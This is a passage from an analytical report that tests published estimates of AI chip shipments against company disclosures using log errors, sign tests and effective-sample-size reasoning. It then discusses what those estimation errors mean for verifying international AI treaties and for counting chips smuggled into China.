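| Hopper to the end of 2024, Epoch AI's February 2025 series | 3.0 million | 2.6 to 4.1 million, after subtracting 2025 sales | −0.11 (−0.31 to +0.13) | Model of Nvidia's total computing power | Weak prior test |
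| Four cloud providers in 2024, Omdia | 975,000 | 1.25 to 1.35 million | −0.29 (−0.33 to −0.25) | Purchases by company | Prior test |
| Trainium2, You and colleagues | 2.5 million | 1.4 to 1.5 million | +0.54 (+0.51 to +0.58) | Data centers | Prior test |
| Trainium2, Morgan Stanley | 1.38 or 1.75 million, with 2024 added | 1.4 to 1.5 million | +0.07 (−0.09 to +0.22) | Packaging capacity | Prior test |
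| Cambricon in 2025, Goldman Sachs | 145,000 | 110,000 to 117,000 | +0.27 (+0.21 to +0.27) | Unpublished | Prior test |
| xAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI | 550,000 H100-equivalents | 550,000 to 800,000 | −0.19 (−0.37 to 0) | Data centers | Limited prior test |
| Meta in 2024, Omdia | 224,000 | Target only: 200,000 or 340,000 | +0.11 or −0.42 | Purchases by company | Neither |

Huawei and Google are missing because they have published no counts. CoreWeave is missing because Epoch AI used the company's count as an input.

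Only the April 2026 version of the xAI estimate can be used as a test, because it was made before the disclosure. By August, Epoch AI had matched the first group of chips at Colossus 2 to SpaceX's description of about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts. The cooling equipment visible there in September 2025 could support 200 megawatts, about 5% less. This close match is encouraging for the satellite method, but the page doesn't show which number the researchers had first.

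To count each company figure only once, the calculations below use six of the nine rows: the later Hopper estimate, Blackwell, the four cloud providers, You and colleagues' Trainium2 estimate, Cambricon and xAI.

### The sign test

A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each error were equally likely to be high or low. The estimates for Blackwell and for the four cloud providers as a group were definitely too low, and those for Trainium2 and Cambricon were definitely too high, so these cases split evenly, two to two. The six cases also split evenly, three to three, if each is classified by the first log error in its row. Adding Meta makes the split four to three, but whether the majority is high or low depends on how one reads Zuckerberg's target.

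The even split among the four cases is weak evidence that estimators have no common tendency. If estimates were too high three times out of four, four cases would still split evenly 21% of the time, compared with 38% if both directions were equally likely. The split therefore favors "no tendency" over that alternative by less than two to one.

Even a lopsided result would have meant little. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, four errors would all run in the same direction one time in eight. Six would do so one time in 32, so all six would have to run in the same direction to pass the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. If estimates were too high three times out of four, that would happen only 18% of the time. Detecting a tendency that strong with 80% reliability takes about 30 independent cases.

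### The mean log error

Averaging the errors takes their size into account, which the sign test does not. The mean of the six log errors is +0.04, so the estimates were about 4% too high on average. But the errors vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.13 (0.32/√6). For six cases, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from −0.29 to +0.38. Estimates of this kind could therefore be anywhere from 25% too low to 46% too high on average.

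Trainium2 alone makes the mean positive. Replacing You and colleagues' estimate with Morgan Stanley's changes it from +0.04 to −0.04.

The three clearest prior tests (Trainium2, Cambricon and the four cloud providers) have a mean error of +0.18, but with only three cases, the 95% interval runs from less than half the true value to more than three times it. Their individual errors were between 0.27 and 0.54 in size, while the two reconciliations missed by 0.07 and 0.17. Researchers who already knew the answer would be expected to make smaller errors, so including the reconciliations probably pulls the mean toward zero.

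### Why six cases count for fewer

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If two estimates share an input, the second adds less information than the first. Suppose that *n* errors all have the same variance σ² and that each pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

Independent errors would give σ² ÷ *n*. The correlated errors are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

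effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between each pair | Effective number for 6 cases | Effective number for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between errors (*r*) is 0.5, six cases are about as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and collecting 94 more would raise that only to about two. The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that all the estimates share.

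The shared part of the error also doesn't show up in the spread of the estimates. If one mistake makes every estimate 20% too high, the estimates differ only because of their other errors, so the standard deviation understates the total error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, allowing for both effects makes the 95% interval for the mean 2.6 times as wide. The average estimate could then be anywhere from less than half the true value to about 2.5 times it.

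Six cases are too few to measure the correlation. A value of 0.5 is probably too high for the whole set, since Omdia, Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI estimated different companies' chips from mostly different evidence. But four of the six estimates come from Epoch AI, and separate organizations can also rely on the same facts. For example, Robonomics' *SpaceX*, a newsletter's analysis of the company's filing, assumes that Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counts the same 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells there, so an error in that mix would affect both estimates in the same way.

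### Shared and offsetting errors

A single price assumption can push a whole series of estimates in one direction. Epoch AI assumed a fixed price of $20,000 per 3-nanometer wafer and estimated more TSMC wafers than SemiAnalysis in every quarter of 2025, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. That price could explain nearly all of this pattern, which a sign test would treat as four independent cases. At about $21,600 per wafer, the two annual totals would match, and the quarterly differences would be +5%, −2%, +3% and −4%. SemiAnalysis's numbers are also estimates, so either firm could be wrong.

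A shared error can also spread from one database to another, such as from Epoch AI's chip counts to its estimates of memory use. Amazon's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory comes to 6% with roughly 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, but it would have been about 11% with the 2 million that You and colleagues had estimated for that year. The research firm TrendForce puts the share at 8%. Checking the memory share after checking the chip count would mostly repeat the same test.

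When a model divides a fixed total, overestimating one part means underestimating another. If Epoch AI's Nvidia model mistakenly assigns $1 billion of Blackwell revenue to Hopper, it adds about 34,000 Hoppers and removes about 26,000 Blackwells. An error in the general price level would move both counts in the same direction. The log errors of +0.07 and −0.17 average −0.05, and each is 0.12 from that average. This suggests that the split between generations caused more of the error than the general price level did. The evidence is limited, though, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Nvidia's total.

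The same happens when Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among five large buyers. If Amazon's share is too high, at least one other share must be too low. Suppose the total is exactly right, and the five errors, in percentage points, have the same typical size and the same correlation between every pair. That correlation must be −0.25, so the denominator in the formula is 1 + 4 × (−0.25) = 0 and the effective number is infinite. The average error is zero however wrong the individual shares are. If all five companies disclosed their purchases, an average error near zero would show only that Nvidia's total was about right.

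A check with different inputs is more useful than another quarter from the same model. Nvidia took a $1.9 billion write-down on unsold H20s in 2025. Companies record inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI divided the write-down by its estimate of what each H20 costs to make. It got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that other reports gave. This match supports the cost estimate without relying on selling prices, but the reported range is not Nvidia's own count.

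### Does the direction depend on the method?

Although the errors balance overall, different methods could still err in opposite directions. Purchase estimates might usually be too low and data-center estimates too high, with revenue models in between. The first errors to compare would fit this pattern: −0.29 for Omdia's cloud buyers, +0.54 for Trainium2, and one error of each sign for Nvidia's two generations.

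Omdia's estimate for Meta was too high or too low depending on how one reads Meta's target, and Nvidia's revenue suggests that Omdia overestimated H100 shipments in the second quarter of 2023. Omdia was clearly too low only for the four cloud providers, and its estimate for them may have covered only part of the year.

Data-center estimates don't have an obvious upward bias either. Epoch AI expects its data-center figures for xAI to be too low in most periods, because a company receives chips before it switches them on. Smaller sites are also easy to miss. xAI reportedly has one in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs, which would add only a few percent to the estimate. Two sites hold nearly all of xAI's chips, so its total could be estimated by adding up known sites, a method that tends to miss chips. The Trainium2 total depended on scaling up from two sites, which can produce errors in either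 direction.

The direction of the error may also depend on whether an estimate relied on plans or records. The Trainium2 estimate relied on Amazon's goal for New Carlisle, and Goldman's figure for Cambricon was a forecast; both were too high. The Blackwell estimate used reported revenue, and Omdia's relied partly on server shipments; both were too low. A plausible reason is that projects often run late and deliveries take time to appear in records.

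But this division was made after the results were known. If two high and two low estimates are split into pairs at random, the two high ones will end up together one time in three, and anyone who tries several ways of dividing the estimates will probably find one that works. Morgan Stanley's forecast is also a partial counterexample, since one version of it was 2% to 8% too low. The pattern is worth checking on new cases, but it isn't yet a reason to adjust estimates.

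### Could the companies' figures be biased?

Log errors measure how far an estimate is from the figure a company disclosed, which may differ from the true number. Estimates will look higher relative to the true number than they are if companies usually round down, and lower if companies exaggerate.

Rounding has a small effect on the average error. Suppose Nvidia rounded down all three of its figures, so that the true totals were 4 to 5 million Hoppers, 3 to 3.5 million Blackwells, and 1.3 to 1.4 million Hoppers for the four cloud providers. Using the middle of each range lowers the mean log error from +0.04 to about zero. It also makes the Hopper estimate slightly too low, so the six cases split four to two. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time.

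Treating a minimum as an exact figure can distort the measured error more. Amazon gave a minimum of 1 million Trainium2 chips in December 2025. If we treat that as the exact count, the January estimate has a log error of +0.92 instead of +0.54. Amazon gave the count around its own conference, and according to *Amazon CEO Reveals Over 1 Million Trainium Chips in Production*, it addressed doubts about whether the company could compete in AI infrastructure. Promotional counts are often minimums. Duprey (2026), *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, covered Huang's September 2026 declaration that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and its headline gave the number of GPUs as "100,000+".

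Definitions that inflate the companies' figures would have the opposite effect. If every company's figure were 10% above the truth, the true log errors would each be about 0.10 higher than calculated, and their mean would rise to +0.14, which is still well within the range of uncertainty.

A shared bias, however, cannot explain why the errors differ so much, because it moves every log error by the same amount. The gap between Omdia's −0.29 and Trainium2's +0.54 would remain. If Amazon had understated its total by enough to make the January estimate correct, and Nvidia had understated its count by the same proportion, Omdia's figure would have been 56% too low instead of 25%. Biases that differ between companies could explain more, but they would have to be large.

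Bias from when companies choose to disclose is harder to rule out. If they mostly announce counts for products that are selling better than expected, the disclosed cases contain too many low estimates, and the true average error is higher than +0.04. Cambricon's count is less open to this bias because it appeared in an annual report instead of a promotional announcement, and Goldman's forecast was too high, which fits this explanation. But the estimate for Trainium2 was also too high, even though Amazon was eager to advertise that product's success.

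Companies sometimes withhold flattering numbers too. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing put the cost of the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure before publication. At about 430 megawatts, the two groups would cost about $1.2 billion in total, or $5,300 for each of their 220,000 Blackwells. Since a Blackwell costs at least $33,000, the figure can't include the chips. An analyst who took it for the full cost and divided SpaceX's $12.7 billion of AI spending in 2025 by it would have estimated 4.7 gigawatts of new capacity, more than four times the total that SpaceX reported the following March.

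## How to use the results in the next estimate

When a disclosure shows that an estimate was wrong, the estimator can replace the estimate with the company's figure, adjust one input, correct future estimates for a suspected bias, or widen the intervals. The cases so far support replacing old figures and widening most intervals, but not a general correction for bias. Adjusting an input helps only if there is evidence about which input was wrong.

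### Choosing what to change

Replacing an estimate with a company's disclosed figure works well for the chips and date that the figure covers. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's count of Trainium2 chips without having to work out which step of its own estimate was wrong. But a disclosed total is soon out of date, and extending it to later quarters requires a model again. Epoch AI estimates quarterly Trainium2 volumes of 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 in 2025, and extends that growth to about 390,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's total gives little information about the growth rate. If the same number of chips had been spread evenly over the four quarters of 2025, the next quarter's figure would be about 270,000, or 30% lower.

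Adjusting an input can improve every later estimate if that input caused the error. Epoch AI could close its 15% shortfall in Blackwells by cutting the average price from about $39,000 to $33,000, or close part of it by moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell. At the lower price, the next $100 billion of Blackwell sales would mean 3.0 million chips, compared with 2.6 million at the old price. An analyst can't tell from Nvidia's total which change is right, and so needs other evidence, such as prices in actual contracts.

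To correct for bias, an estimator averages past log errors and divides the next estimate by the exponential of that average. The log errors in four past cases are +0.07 for Hopper, −0.17 for Blackwell, −0.29 for Omdia's four cloud buyers and +0.58 for Trainium2. Their mean is +0.05, which would lower the next estimate by 5%. Without Trainium2 the mean is −0.13, which would raise it by 14%. This correction is not worth making, because leaving out one case reverses its direction.

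A more cautious estimator could apply only part of the correction:

correction = mean error × *b*² ÷ (*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *s* is the standard deviation of their errors, and *b* is the typical size of shared bias, as judged before seeing the data. With *b* = 0.10, *s* = 0.39 and *n* = 4, the correction shrinks to about a fifth of the mean error, or 1%.

An analyst can widen the interval without knowing what caused the errors or whether the estimates ran high or low, but a wide interval may be too vague for the decision at hand.

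### How much to widen

The root mean square (RMS) of the log errors measures their typical size, regardless of direction. For the four cases it is √((0.07² + 0.17² + 0.29² + 0.58²) ÷ 4), or 0.34. If the log errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a 90% interval extends 1.645 times the RMS in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(1.645 × 0.34), or about 1.7. An estimate of 1 million chips would then have a 90% interval from about 590,000 to 1.7 million.

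| Errors used | RMS | Factor for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| All four, with Meta as the fourth cloud buyer (−0.19) | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Without Trainium2 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Without Trainium2, with Meta as the fourth cloud buyer | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Cloud buyers, Trainium2 and Cambricon (+0.27) | 0.41 | 1.9 |

Using −0.19 for the cloud buyers instead of the correct −0.29 makes little difference while Trainium2 is in the set, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The Trainium2 error is twice the cloud buyers' error, so its square is four times as large and makes up about three-quarters of the sum of squares. The factor of 1.7 therefore depends mostly on one bad estimate. Leaving that estimate out would lower the factor to 1.4, but this would be hard to defend because Amazon's count was far outside the range that factor gives around 2.5 million.

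A factor of 1.7 is probably still too small. Four errors give only a rough idea of the true spread, and the usual correction, a *t*-distribution, replaces 1.645 with 2.13 and raises the factor to about 2. The two smallest errors, for Hopper and Blackwell, also lower the RMS, and they come from reconciliations. The last row of the table uses only estimates made before the disclosure, and its factor is 1.9 without correcting for the small number of cases.

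The same error factor shouldn't apply to every estimation method. Epoch AI estimates 6.84 million Hopper and Blackwell chips combined, and a factor of 1.7 would give a range of 4.0 to 11.6 million. The model assigns these chips about $226 billion of revenue, so the average price would be $56,000 for 4.0 million chips and $19,500 for 11.6 million. The first price is probably more than even a Blackwell cost, and the second is below the lowest reported H100 price. Revenue therefore limits how wrong this total can be, while the Trainium2 estimate had no comparable limit.

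A factor of about 1.3 seems reasonable for Nvidia's worldwide totals, 1.6 for purchases by individual companies, and at least 2 for totals scaled up from a few data centers. Each factor is based on only one or two cases, so a single new disclosure could change it considerably.

### What tuning costs

If an analyst sets the price per chip to revenue divided by the disclosed number of chips, dividing revenue by that price returns exactly the disclosed number, even if the revenue figure is wrong. The analyst can then no longer use the disclosed number to test the model. When Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices, it moved them only part of the way toward the price that would match the disclosed total.

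Any error in the company's statement also enters later estimates. Suppose Hopper revenue was $126 billion and the analyst divides it by Jensen Huang's total of 4 million chips to get an average price of $31,500. If Huang had rounded down from 4.4 million, the true average was about $28,600. The analyst would then estimate that the next $10 billion of sales represented 317,000 chips instead of 349,000, which is 9% too low. Comparing the estimate with Huang's total would not reveal the error.

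Tuning an estimate to a company's own count still makes sense for anyone who needs the best current number, because that count is good evidence. An estimator can avoid most of the drawbacks by giving users the tuned version and keeping an untuned one for testing. Treating a tuned estimate and the company's figure as separate sources counts the same evidence twice.

### A record that would allow real tests

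A useful forecast record would contain the following for each estimate:

- the date, with a frozen copy of the data and code
- the exact quantity, including the product, region, owner and delivery date, whether dies or packages count as chips, and whether the chips must be operating
- a median with its 5th and 95th percentiles
- every company disclosure that influenced the inputs
- rules for converting phrases such as "over 1.4 million" into a range

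Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU volume for the first quarter of 2026 at 441,000, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. If Google disclosed its shipments for that quarter, readers could check the interval against the actual number, although the interval may be too wide because its limits are the sums of the limits for two TPU models. The estimate for Amazon in the same quarter is 390,000 Trainium2 chips, plus or minus 30%, with no stated probability that the actual number falls in that range. It also counts all of Amazon's output as Trainium2, although Trainium3 production had begun, so it would be hard to compare with a disclosure that separated the two.

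Leaving some disclosures out of the fitting would give more tests of the model. An estimator could, for example, tune prices to match Nvidia's worldwide total and reserve Nvidia's count for the four cloud providers to test how the model divides chips among buyers. But researchers who already know the reserved count may be influenced by it when they tune the model. It is safer to freeze the code before a disclosure and rerun it afterward with only the latest revenue added. Any change to prices or market shares would belong in the tuned version.

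The record should also include forecasts for products that may sell badly, because a list of forecasts that couldn't be checked against a company disclosure would show which kinds of chips the estimates haven't been tested on.

### Counting a country's chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors verifying a treaty cap on ownership of AI computing power would need declarations of what each party owns and evidence that nobody has large undeclared clusters. Inspectors could look for hidden chips by subtracting declared chips from estimated production, but a small percentage error in the production estimate can become a large percentage error in the number of hidden chips.

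*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. It counts 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have known owners. It argues that much of the remaining 4.5 million can probably be traced too, which leaves about a million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But a 5% error in the world total would be about a million chips, as large as the limit itself. The paper calls its units chips, but its world total is close to Epoch AI's cumulative total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If the figures are in H100-equivalents, a million could mean only 400,000 Blackwells.

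According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the counts for "known" owners are also mostly shares of estimated sales. If the estimated world total is 5% too low, those counts will tend to be too low as well, so the remainder will be off by only about 0.2 million chips. Under a treaty, actual declarations would replace those shares, and the remainder would be off by the whole error in the world total, a million chips. A cautious inspector would therefore subtract declarations from the upper limit of estimated production instead of the median.

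Suppose inspectors investigate any country whose estimated stock is at least 25% above its declaration. With a typical log error of 0.34, they would wrongly flag an honest country about a quarter of the time. A country that hid 20% of its chips would escape half the time, because its true stock would be exactly 25% above its declaration and the estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below that level. Reducing the typical error to 0.20 would cut false alarms to 13%, but inspectors would still miss the cheating country half the time unless they lowered the threshold.

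Some proposals require much greater precision. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI 2040 plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Friedman objects that states would still have to trust those baseline declarations. One percent of Epoch AI's total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, far less than the error in any current estimate of the total. Small amounts of computing power may also matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running existing models takes relatively few chips, so checks on chip use would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

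Records of individual chips are better suited to this task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests putting a physical identifier on each AI chip and requiring makers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips from production over searching for data centers, since fewer than 20 plants make the necessary chips and a state could build data centers in secret. Sales records may also expose classified programs, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

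Inspectors could then use estimates to check the register as a whole. If TSMC's revenue implied 15% more chips than the register listed, they would have a reason to ask why. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, and temporarily shutting down AI clusters only in extreme cases. A 15% gap is within the range of ordinary estimation errors, so on its own it would justify little more than a request for clarification.

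Estimates also affect how much equipment inspectors order. Baker and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 to illustrate how many monitoring devices a treaty might need. Epoch AI now estimates 2.7 million Hopper chips for that year, including H200s. A treaty body that had used the forecast to order one device per chip would have been 26% to 44% short.

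### When someone is hiding chips

Most of the errors measured so far involve American companies that publish audited revenue and want investors to know about their sales. A party that conceals chips can distort the evidence, so the same error margins may not apply to estimates of its chips. Successful concealment would also tend to make those estimates too low.

Estimates of smuggled chips can be more uncertain than estimates of sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of about 2.3 below the estimate and 2.4 above it, compared with 1.5 each way for most of Epoch AI's sales estimates.

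Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adjusted public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents for false reports and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each one sold and added an allowance for chips that bypassed them, which gave 700,000. The first estimate depends most on the detection rate. If authorities and journalists found 80% of smuggled chips, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000; if they found 10%, the total would be 3 million. Epoch AI based its central value of about 25% on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and company disclosures are unlikely to show whether it is right.

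Other estimates provide limited support. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, well inside Epoch AI's interval. But he started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the same work for its vendor calculation. Comparing methods that use different inputs would be more informative. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of chips from every source with an estimate of what China would need to train and run its AI models.

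Hidden transfers can make national counts wrong even when the worldwide shipment estimate is right. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No one has proven that the other roughly 50,000 went to China. A physical inspection revealed this gap, but even a perfect count of Nvidia's sales would have missed it, because the count would include all 136,000 GPUs without showing which country had them.

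An international body would also have to decide how much of its method to publish. Publishing more would let outsiders test its estimates, but a violator could also learn which evidence to hide. A data center underground or underwater, for instance, could escape satellite searches. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of verification and keeping others confidential. For chip counts, the body could deposit dated estimates with a neutral party before each inspection and release them afterward. Inspectors' counts could then provide a check on the estimates without relying on companies to volunteer figures, though only at sites the inspectors could find.
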